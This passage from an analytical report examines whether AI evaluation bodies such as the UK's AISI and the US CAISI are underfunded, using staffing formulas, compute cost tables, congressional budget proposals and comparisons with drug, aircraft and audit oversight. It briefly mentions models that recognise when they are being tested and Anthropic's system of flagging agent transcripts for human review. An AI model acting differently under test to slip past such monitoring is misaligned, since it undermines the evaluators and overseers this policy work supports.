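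Experience is harder to include in a staff count. If a new graduate replaces a team lead who designed the institute's biology tests, the headcount recovers but the institute has still lost the lead's skill. Whoever measures the losses could weight each leaver by years of experience or, more simply, report the loss rate for senior staff separately.

With numbers this small, a single year's rate is a weak guide to the trend. If the underlying rate stayed at seven departures a year, the actual count would still vary by chance between two and 12 in most years. METR has 25 technical staff, so one extra departure would raise its rate by four percentage points.

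A list of prominent departures isn't enough to calculate this rate, because it leaves out the total number of staff and any leavers journalists didn't notice. Two institutes with 100 staff each could both have five reported departures to developers, but if 25 junior staff also left one of them unreported, its loss rate would be 30%, compared with 5% at the other. A list can also exaggerate losses. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, but that was turnover in a single post and doesn't show how many of its engineers stayed.

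A better method is to start with everyone employed on a fixed date and find out where each of them is a year later. Outsiders could do this for METR, which lists its staff on its website, by comparing an archived copy of the list with the current one and looking up the public profiles of those who left. This misses anyone who joined and left within the year, and some profiles will be out of date. AISI gives only a rounded staff total, but a minister could answer a parliamentary question with its average number of technical staff, leavers by destination, finished secondments, and vacancies.

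## Estimating how much testing capacity would be enough

Whether an institute has enough staff and money depends on the work it is supposed to do, so a needs-based estimate starts by listing its duties. The analyst then decides how many models the institute must test and how quickly, works out the staff, computing and contracts this requires, and compares their cost with the actual budget.

The speed required can matter more than the number of models. For any period:

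staff needed = evaluations × person-weeks per evaluation ÷ weeks available

Suppose an institute must test 20 models a year in four areas, such as biology and hacking, and each evaluation takes six person-weeks. The 80 evaluations need 480 person-weeks, or about 11 people working 45 weeks a year. But if three developers each finish a model at the same time and want results within two weeks, the institute would need 36 people to complete the 72 person-weeks of work. With four weeks, it would need 18. The extra staff could build new tests between releases. This calculation assumes that people can divide the work between them, which becomes less true as the deadline gets shorter.

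### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP's May 2026 estimate for CAISI is the most detailed public example of the method. IFP grouped CAISI's duties, taken from the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's 2025 announcement about the centre, into four workstreams. It estimated how many staff each workstream would need after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with those of institutes such as AISI.

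The estimate uses an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person, which is the top federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8, a ratio from NIST's budget. Dividing each workstream's cost by the unrounded figure, about $351,000, gives the number of people that money would pay for.

| Workstream | Cost | People implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
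| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **148** |

All four divisions come out very close to whole numbers, so these lines probably contain nothing but staff costs.

IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and another 10% for overhead. Contracts and grants add 10% of the resulting subtotal, and computing adds 8%. These steps give slightly less than IFP's published total of $84 million. With 15 to 25 support staff, the staff bill is $57 million to $61 million, overhead raises it to between $63 million and $67 million, and contracts and computing bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical employees. Perhaps IFP applied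 its ratio separately to different kinds of support, such as leadership and operations, which could be checked in the spreadsheet that accompanies the estimate.

Working backwards from $84 million with IFP's percentages gives roughly $64.7 million for staff, $6.5 million for overhead, $7.1 million for contracts and $5.7 million for computing. The overhead line may count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs. Without that line, the total would be about $76 million. The total could also be too high or too low because IFP uses one salary for everybody, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

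The $84 million would pay for all of CAISI's duties under the plan. IFP also estimates that a limited version would cost $26 million. It would run the main tests of new models for weapons, hacking and foreign backdoors, but do little work with industry or other countries. If staff took the same share of the budget, the limited centre would employ about 57 people and the full one about 184. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in early 2026, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

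Much of this work isn't testing. Only four of the 15 CAISI tasks that the America First Policy Institute lists under the Action Plan are evaluations. The two workstreams that include testing make up $38.3 million of IFP's $52 million. With their share of support, contracts and computing, they would cost about $62 million, so IFP's full version would spend at most that much on evaluation.

The estimate is weakest at the second step of the method. IFP wants CAISI to assess all models regularly, but its published explanation doesn't specify how many models that means or how soon results are due. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether 39 people are enough to monitor AI and run the evaluations. In the example above, three simultaneous releases would occupy 36 of the 39 for two weeks.

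### Whether $6 million would cover the computing

Computing makes up less than 7% of IFP's total. The table gives the cost of the 80 evaluations in the earlier example, each with 100 tasks run six times, based on the token prices and run lengths from the discussion of testing costs.

| Type of run | Cost per evaluation | Cost of 80 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens, at $1 per million | $30,000 | $2.4 million |
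| The same, with three harnesses | $90,000 | $7.2 million |
| 50 million tokens, at $15 per million | $450,000 | $36 million |
| 1 billion tokens, at $1 per million | $600,000 | $48 million |

IFP's $5.7 million easily covers the first row but none of the others. The second row is reasonable, since IFP itself writes that finding a model's highest capabilities takes experiments with different set-ups. The last row is closer to what tests of week-long tasks would need. Replacing $5.7 million with $48 million would raise the total budget from $84 million to about $126 million.

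The computing line looks reasonable for routine tests in 2026 but too low for the longest tasks, and it will probably become less adequate. If the tokens needed per run grew as fast as METR's time horizons and prices stayed the same, the $2.4 million in the first row would rise to about $24 million within a year. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a later report on AI systems that do AI research, still calls for "at least $84 million per year".

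A needs-based estimate should include the full price of access to developers' models, then show donated access as a deduction. Free access could lower an institute's costs, but an institute that relied on it would have to cut its testing if a developer withdrew the credits.

The 7% figure also looks low against CAISI's present budget of $15 million. At $350,000 each, 20 to 30 employees cost $7 million to $10.5 million a year, which leaves $4.5 million to $8 million, or 30% to 53% of the budget, for everything else. In IFP's full version, contracts and computing together take 15%. Some of CAISI's money may have gone unspent, but the America First Policy Institute says the agency has fewer staff for its budget than most agencies because it depends on costly computing.

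Some evaluations require the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who stole them could run the model, so an institute that holds them needs its own secure computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre called CAISI+ and cites an estimate that such work would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year would cost $2.2 million to $9 million. IFP's computing budget could pay for about 325 chips at that price.

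But an ordinary rented cluster would not be secure enough. The Federation wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand attacks by hostile states. It puts the set-up cost of CAISI+ at $155 million to $275 million. Spread over ten years, that would add $16 million to $28 million a year. IFP's $84 million does not include construction. Secure capacity is also scarce within government. In 2025 the US military's Central Command bought 28 H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer described them as a huge amount of computing by the Defense Department's standards.

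The Federation's estimate of running costs is also higher, at $67 million to $155 million a year for 80 to 150 technical staff. That is about $840,000 to $1 million per technical employee, compared with IFP's $570,000. Part of the extra money would pay for duties that IFP leaves out or emphasizes less, including emergency assessments for the president and research on keeping AI under control.

### Matching the UK's share of government spending

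To support its estimate, IFP writes that if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on its AI evaluation centre as the UK does, the centre would get $850 million a year. That number seems too high.

AISI receives about £66 million a year, or about 0.005% of Britain's roughly £1.35 trillion in public spending. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, and the same share of that is about $340 million, 40% of IFP's $850 million. British public spending includes schools and local services, which American states and cities mostly pay for, so it may be fairer to use spending at every level of American government. That total is around $11 trillion, which gives about $540 million. For the federal calculation to give $850 million, AISI's budget would have to be about £164 million.

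IFP may have used a narrower British total. £66 million as a share of about £540 billion, applied to the American total of $7 trillion, gives about $850 million. £540 billion is close to the day-to-day budgets of British government departments, which leave out most welfare payments and debt interest. The American total includes both.

Even the corrected figure is four times what IFP asks for, but it is a poor guide to need. Testing a model for biological knowledge costs about the same in London as in Washington, and although the US government spends about four times as much as the British government, an American institute doesn't have four times as many frontier models to test. IFP's comparison with AISI's actual budget is more useful. AISI's budget for 2026/27 is about $80 million, nearly the same as the cost of the full version of CAISI.

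### Congress looks for a number

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee debated Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. CAISI would have to offer developers voluntary evaluations, some of them classified, and assess American and foreign models. It would also work on security, help write standards, and follow AI trends at home and abroad. By IFP's method, $20 million would pay for about 44 people, fewer than in its limited version.

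Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he admitted nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed, but expected to have a better idea before the whole House considered the bill. The bill would also let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte withdrew a proposal to lift that limit, again accepting that the right number wasn't clear.

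Hardly anyone seems to have defended $20 million as the right amount. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin fully supported an increase and said funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". He wanted to settle the number later so that it would not endanger the bill.

According to the House Science Committee's record, members added duties to the bill, including work on standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research. They then approved it 29 to 0 and left the $20 million unchanged.

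The $100 million doesn't appear to be based on a list of duties either. Earlier that month, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) had proposed the same amount for fiscal 2027 to 2029. The amount is probably not right for both bills, because that draft lists 27 duties for CAISI and the committee's text listed seven before the additions. One of the draft's 27 duties is to license and supervise private organisations that would audit developers, which could be a large job.

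| Proposal | Annual budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | $20 million | No calculation given |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Staffing for reduced duties |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | No calculation given |
| IFP, full version | $84 million | Staffing for all Action Plan duties |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus set-up | Staffing and secure computing for wider duties |
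| Withdrawn amendment | $100 million | No calculation given |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | $100 million | No calculation given |

Four of these proposals include a figure between $80 million and $100 million, as does IFP's. This agreement is weaker support for that range than it looks, because only IFP and the Federation began their estimates with staffing, and they were estimating the cost of different centres.

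The House bill could eventually produce better evidence. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study how much funding CAISI needs. It would also require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals, performance measures and staffing gaps. If the report also gave the number of models tested and how many days the testing took, it would supply most of what IFP's estimate lacks.

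The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its fiscal 2027 funding bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

### Drugs, aircraft and company accounts

Older industries have had decades to work out how much testing to pay for and who should pay. Their spending is hard to use as a benchmark for AI because the official figures often cover only one part of the testing system.

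In American drug review, the company pays for the clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the results. The company also pays the agency a fee, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application with clinical data. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office reported estimates of the average cost of developing a new drug, including failures, that ranged from under $1 billion to over $2 billion. The fee is therefore about 0.2% to 0.5% of development cost.

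The 0.5% figure is a poor guide to what AI testing should cost as a share of development, because the fee covers only part of the FDA's work. Most drug testing happens in the trials, which are a large part of the development cost itself, and including them would make the share much larger. A company also can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and CAISI has no such power over AI models. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, and the company has to wait. An AI tester with four days and no power to delay a release could not do the same job even with the same money. A developer can also change a model, or the tools it works with, a few weeks after the test, whereas an approved drug keeps the same formula.

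Aircraft certification gives a better idea of how much work one government review can take. The manufacturer pays for its own engineering tests and test flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funded largely by taxes on flying, checks the design against safety rules and lets some of the manufacturer's employees do certain checks on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that certifying the Boeing 737 MAX had taken five years, 297 test flights and 110,000 hours of FAA staff time. At 1,800 hours a year, that is 61 person-years, or about 12 people working full-time for five years. At IFP's $350,000 per person-year, that staff time would cost about $21 million.

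Two of those aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system from the FAA. More hours would have done little to help reviewers who didn't know what to examine, and an AI institute that sees only a finished model through a capped connection has a similar problem. The cost of reviewing an aircraft is also a poor guide to the cost of testing AI. A manufacturer may sell one aircraft design for decades, which makes a five-year review tolerable. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so AI testers need to repeat a much shorter process many times.

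The crash tests that ABC News contrasts with AI testing are closer to what CAISI does, because the government runs them itself and publishes the results. But engineers can repeat the same physical test on finished products for years, while AI evaluators have to keep replacing their tests as models improve.

In financial auditing, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, who checks a sample of its records against accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board then inspects the auditors. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, paid mostly by listed companies in proportion to their market value. That covers oversight of the auditors of thousands of companies, and the audits themselves cost far more. Supervising the auditors of frontier AI developers should take far fewer inspectors, because there are only a handful of developers. But each AI audit could be much harder, because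 nobody has an equivalent of accounting's detailed, long-established rules for judging whether a model is safe.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would create a similar system for AI, with CAISI as the oversight board. CAISI could charge large developers and the licensed auditors enough to recover its costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, which CAISI could use without a new appropriation. If five developers split a $100 million annual bill equally, each would pay $20 million a year. CAISI would set the fees by regulation, so a developer could not reduce its payment because it disliked a test result.

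## Calculating the ratios and judging the claim of underfunding

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is 64% of the $140 million that a training run of 10^26 FLOP might cost, but about 0.2% of the nearly $40 billion that Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 is 11% of the cost of the run and 0.04% of the $40 billion.

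The same budgets can therefore look generous or tiny, depending on the comparison. Both comparisons are flawed, because a year's budget covers tests of many models and the $40 billion includes computing used to serve Anthropic's customers.

### Evaluation shares for 2026

All figures in the table are in dollars for calendar year 2026. The low estimate for all outside evaluation is $60 million. This is $12 million for independent evaluators plus half of the $97 million that AISI and CAISI plan to spend, assuming that half of the institutes' work is testing. The high estimate is $160 million, which is $62 million for independent evaluators plus the institutes' full $97 million.

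| Evaluation spending | One run of 10^26 FLOP ($140 million) | Anthropic's R&D compute ($16 billion) | All Anthropic's compute ($29 billion) | All Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute ($79 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, $84 million | 60% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CAISI, $14 million | 10% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Independent evaluators, $12–62 million | 9–44% | 0.08–0.4% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.02–0.08% |
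| All outside evaluation, $60–160 million | 43–114% | 0.4–1.0% | 0.2–0.6% | 0.08–0.2% |
| Anthropic's own testing, $100–1,430 million | 71–1,020% | 0.7–7.9% | 0.3–4.9% | Blank |

The $16 billion is the midpoint of the $14 billion to $18 billion estimated for Anthropic's R&D compute. For the range for Anthropic's own testing, the low estimate is divided by $14 billion and the high estimate by $18 billion, because those are the amounts they were calculated from. The last column adds the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

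Anthropic's R&D compute is the best comparison for its own testing, since the company spends both amounts over the same year. Outside evaluators test several companies' models, so the last column is a better comparison for them, although it includes customer use and leaves out Google DeepMind and other developers. If half of the $79 billion went to R&D, spending on outside evaluation would equal about 0.15% to 0.4% of the two companies' R&D compute. This rough estimate is probably the fairest single figure for outside testing.

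All these shares are somewhat too high because the evaluation budgets include salaries and the compute figures do not. If developers spent a third as much on research staff as on R&D compute, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, the shares of R&D spending would fall by about a quarter.

The single-run column is the least reliable. Depending on chip prices and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP could cost from $105 million to $560 million, so AISI's share could range from 80% down to 15%. For a run of 10^27 FLOP costing $1.4 billion, the share would be 6%. A fairer comparison for one release would use only the cost of testing that model. Four evaluations like the earlier $506,000 example would cost about $2 million, or 1.4% of a $140 million run.

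### Errors that make the share look smaller

Dividing one year's testing budget by many years of computing commitments understates testing's share. AISI's planned 2026 budget of $80 million is 0.009% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, but its share of the company's 2026 compute is about 30 times as large. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. Spread evenly from November 2026, that is about $108 billion a year. AISI's budget would be 0.07% of that annual amount, which is still small but eight times its share of the full commitments.

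Another mistake is to compare one institute with a whole industry. CAISI's $14 million is about 0.001% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies invest in AI infrastructure, but according to Epoch AI, most of that investment probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The $14 million also excludes spending by every other organisation that tests the same models.

Leaving out developers' own testing probably causes the largest error. Adding Anthropic's estimated testing to all outside evaluation would make the total 1.6 to 25 times as large, and including other developers' testing would raise it further. A claim about outside testing alone is reasonable if the speaker states that limit, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to support the broader claim that "evaluation gets 0.2% of the money."

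Careless comparisons can also make the share look too large, for instance if someone presents the 6% that EconoTimes reported for safety work as Anthropic's evaluation share.

### Published totals

The best-known total comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review by investor Nathan Benaich's firm. Introducing the 2025 edition, Air Street Press (2025) wrote that 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, "less than frontier labs burn in a day".

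The $133 million a day in the second half of that sentence would come to $48.5 billion a year. In 2025, OpenAI's costs were $34 billion and Anthropic's were about $9.7 billion, which together come to $120 million a day. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would very likely take the total past $133 million. The comparison therefore holds if "burn" means everything the laboratories spend together, but it probably fails if "burn" has its usual business meaning of money lost. Anthropic's projected loss for 2025 was $5.2 billion, or $14 million a day, according to Epoch AI. For combined losses to reach $48.5 billion, the other laboratories would have had to lose about $43 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire costs.

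The $133 million is harder to trace. It was partly a forecast, since the State of AI Report came out on 9 October 2025. Air Street Press does not name the 11 organisations in its introduction or separate testing from other research. The figure also leaves out AISI, because it covers only American organisations. People sometimes repeat it as spending on external safety evaluation and compare it with nearly $100 billion for training and infrastructure, which changes the meaning of both numbers. The estimate of $12 million to $62 million for independent evaluators in 2026 suggests that well under half of the $133 million paid for testing, though the years and organisations differ.

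*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of how much money new AI wealth could bring to the field, implies a larger total. It equates $326 million with about 1.5 times all safety funding in 2025, which puts that funding at roughly $217 million. This could easily be consistent with the $133 million, because funding can exceed spending and can go to organisations in any country. But it is also a figure for AI safety as a whole.

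Government announcements can inflate a total in the same way. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million of the funding for AISI's Alignment Project comes from OpenAI. Counting the whole project as public money for testing would therefore get the source and the purpose partly wrong.

There seems to be no published total for evaluation spending alone. A useful total would come with a list of the organisations included, each one's spending for the same year, and the share of that spending that went to testing.

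### The case that evaluation is underfunded

Development spending has grown much faster than AISI's budget. AISI's plan for 2025/26 was worth $93 million, or 2.3% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. In 2026 the share is about 0.5%, and AISI would have needed about $360 million this year to keep it at 2.3%. AISI's additional £120 million would raise its annual budget by two-thirds if the government spreads the money over three years. At the fourfold annual growth that You estimates, Anthropic's compute spending rises by two-thirds in less than five months.

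Growth matters most if evaluators have more to test as developers spend more. They probably do, since a developer with more computing power can train more versions of its models and release them more often. But nobody chose 2.3% as a target, so falling below it doesn't show that AISI is underfunded.

The comparison between duties and resources is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what developers spend. Now that its loan has run out, CAISI has $10 million a year, which would be too little even if a limited version of its duties cost half of IFP's $26 million estimate. People with little reason to exaggerate the need, including the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, also support more money for it. The argument is weaker for AISI, since nobody has published a comparable estimate of what its duties cost.

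Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks to work with unreleased models. Their reports are good evidence of too little testing but much weaker evidence of too little money, because developers set the short windows and usage caps. Axios also spoke to only some testers and did not report how many evaluations they had cut short. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one expensive benchmark, which is a clearer example of a budget limiting a test.

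### Why a low share doesn't prove it

No share is naturally correct. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In the baseline case, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Whether taking computing from capability research is also worthwhile depends on how much customers gain when the period of rapid progress ends.

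In this model, the right amount of computing for safety research therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, how quickly the research produces results, and how much service people will give up. Those inputs are very uncertain, and Gan models safety research in general, so the results can't be used to set a target for evaluation. But the model shows why two careful people could reasonably choose very different shares of computing for safety.

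In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that someone who values a life at $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. Applied to about 340 million Americans, the same value would justify a $100 million evaluation budget if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by three in 100 million. This is a strong argument for spending more than governments do now, provided that testing reduces the risk at all. It helps much less in choosing between $100 million and $1 billion, because that depends on what the extra $900 million would achieve, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

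Testing costs also need not rise with training costs. In the earlier example, reusing an existing evaluation on two more models costs $126,000. That is 0.09% of a $140 million training run and 0.009% of a $1.4 billion one, for the same testing. Even if the larger models' tokens cost five times as much, the evaluation would cost only $270,000.

More capable models cost more to evaluate because they need longer and harder tasks. If the cost of those tasks rises faster than the cost of training, evaluation spending could grow as a share of training cost and still fall further short of what evaluators need. A low share, on the other hand, can suggest underfunding where there is none.

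Compute shares have another weakness as a measure of safety work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't measure the company's whole effort. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but any test that depends mainly on experts reading transcripts does need less computing.

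Internal testing is the biggest unknown. According to AI News's coverage of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks the index tracks. The index acknowledges that companies do red-teaming and alignment tests, but finds that they rarely publish results on a common set of benchmarks. Published results therefore can't show whether developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on good internal tests. If they do, evaluation as a whole may have enough money while independent evaluation has far too little.

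Some budgets have also grown. HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI only a year after the department had planned a cut. This increase counts against the claim that governments are neglecting testing. There is far better support for the narrower claim that Britain is paying for much more testing than the United States.

### Do the problems follow from voluntary access?

The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan argues that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from access being voluntary. If he is right, larger budgets would ease these problems without removing their cause. His argument is more convincing for some of them than for others.

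Developers' control over access helps explain why testing windows are short. A developer decides when testers get the model and when the public does, and a tester who demands another two weeks risks getting no access next time. Making access compulsory wouldn't fix this by itself, because a developer could still admit testers for only four days. The law would also have to set a minimum testing period or let testers delay a release.

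Usage caps may also be a security measure, which would explain a tight cap on a few testers better than a shortage of computing would. The billion tokens a day in the earlier example would be worth $1,000, while Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A cap on METR's donated access would have limited the theft of credits in March 2026, and Open Philanthropy had warned in its call for proposals that rising security requirements would make access harder for outsiders. Those requirements would remain even if access were compulsory.

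Chan's explanation is weakest for the cost of benchmarks. EquiStamp's chief executive says that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices of the unpublished software flaws he would need. A right of access to models would not lower those prices. Cisco had complete access to the security models it was building but still had to develop a new benchmark, because existing ones could not measure them properly. Longer tasks also need more paid human hours, whoever owns the model.

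Voluntary cooperation may still make good benchmarks harder to sell. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one frontier company dismissed his concern about buying flaws and suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. An evaluator who depends on that company's goodwill would struggle to insist on the safer, more expensive method.

The argument could be properly tested if evaluators published the date they received each model, its release date, and the usage cap. If Chan is right, evaluators with a legal or contractual right to a model should get longer windows than those without one, and access should tend to get worse after a critical report. If windows shorten just as much for evaluators with firm rights, the speed of releases is a more likely cause.

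### Measuring a shortage directly

An institute could show whether it is underfunded without mentioning training costs. It would publish at the start of each year which models it expects to test, in which areas and how precisely, and report at the end what it failed to do and why. The table shows a year's results for an invented institute with 100 posts that planned 80 evaluations, covering 20 models in four areas each.

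| Measure | Result | Causes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Models released without a test | 4 of 20 | No access (3); no staff available (1) |
| Evaluations dropped on the other 16 models | 9 of 64 | Cost (6); no valid test (3) |
| Completed evaluations with too large a standard error | 15 of 55 | Usage cap (10); cost (5) |
| Median delay in results | 9 days after release | Access began 5 days before release; testing took 14 |
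| Unfilled posts | 10, for six months on average | No suitable applicants (7); no money for salaries (3) |

The institute completed 55 of its 80 evaluations. Of the 25 it missed, 12 were on the three models it could not get, four were on the model it had no staff for, six cost too much and three had no valid test. So lack of money directly prevented about a quarter of the missed evaluations. At $126,000 to $506,000 each, the six unaffordable evaluations would have cost about $0.8 million to $3 million in total. That estimate would be far more useful to a finance ministry than a percentage of Anthropic's compute.

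Error margins belong in the list because an institute can hide a shortage by running each test fewer times. A report that covers every model looks complete even if each test had only 20 runs. Publishing the target standard error beside the result would make the small number of runs visible.

An institute that wants a larger budget could abuse these measures by planning more tests than it needs and then reporting most of them as dropped for cost. Publishing the plan in advance helps, as does asking outside experts whether the planned tests are worth doing. "Release" also needs a definition, since developers update models often. A simple rule would be to count every new model and any update that clearly improves performance on a standard set of tasks.

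This requires little new information. Evaluators already know which tests they dropped, and CAISI could report totals to Congress even though it has stopped publishing its research.

### Telling a shortage of money from other shortages

The most useful question is what an evaluator would do differently with twice the budget. For one evaluation, the amount of testing is roughly the smallest of these:

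completed runs = minimum of (runs the money buys, runs the developer allows, runs the staff can check)

Suppose an evaluator has $30,000 for runs that cost $50 each, enough for 600. The developer allows only 100 runs during the testing window, and the staff have time to check 300. The evaluator completes 100 runs, and doubling its budget would not change that. If the developer lifted the cap, staff time would limit the evaluator to 300. The budget would become the limit only if the evaluator also hired enough staff to check more than 600. Someone who saw only the final bill of $5,000 might conclude that the evaluator needed a larger budget, even though it had $25,000 left.

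Unspent money is therefore good evidence that something other than money is in short supply. If AISI's accounts showed that it had spent much less than its planned £69 million in 2025/26, and it had also dropped tests, the cause would probably be difficulty hiring staff or getting access to models. Money that arrives late in the year can also go unspent while tests are dropped, so it matters when the funding arrived. An evaluator that spends its whole budget, has models waiting to be tested and can state what each missing test would cost has a much stronger claim to be underfunded.

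When there are too few people, funded posts stay empty or transcripts go unread. According to IT之家, Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers. Reading 50 may be enough if the software ranks the transcripts well. Reviewers could check this by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the software left out. The number of serious problems they found would show whether the company needs more reviewers.

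Money can slowly relieve a shortage of people by funding higher pay and training. *AI safety philanthropic capital* assumes a limit on how fast the field can grow and finds that it couldn't use all the money available each year until 2033. Today's evaluators could still be underfunded, because the model's target is $6.84 billion a year, more than 30 times the total it implies for 2025. A field that can't absorb that much could make good use of twice its present funding.

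Without valid methods, more testing produces more data but doesn't change what anyone can conclude from it. Signs that valid methods are missing are benchmarks on which every leading model scores near the top, models that recognise the test, and experts who disagree about what a high score would mean. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a serious risk, meaning that a high score would show that a model could cause great harm. Many tests can only rule a risk out, by showing that a model fails at something easier. Running such a test ten times as often won't help once models start to pass it.

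Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for work on these problems and said it was ready to provide "substantial funding" for well-designed benchmarks. Better benchmarks therefore depend on good proposals as well as money. Its previous call, in November 2023, funded benchmarks that testers had used by early 2025 to evaluate frontier models before release. Money can therefore buy better methods, but they take more than a year to develop, so new funding would not help an evaluator who needs them for a release next week.
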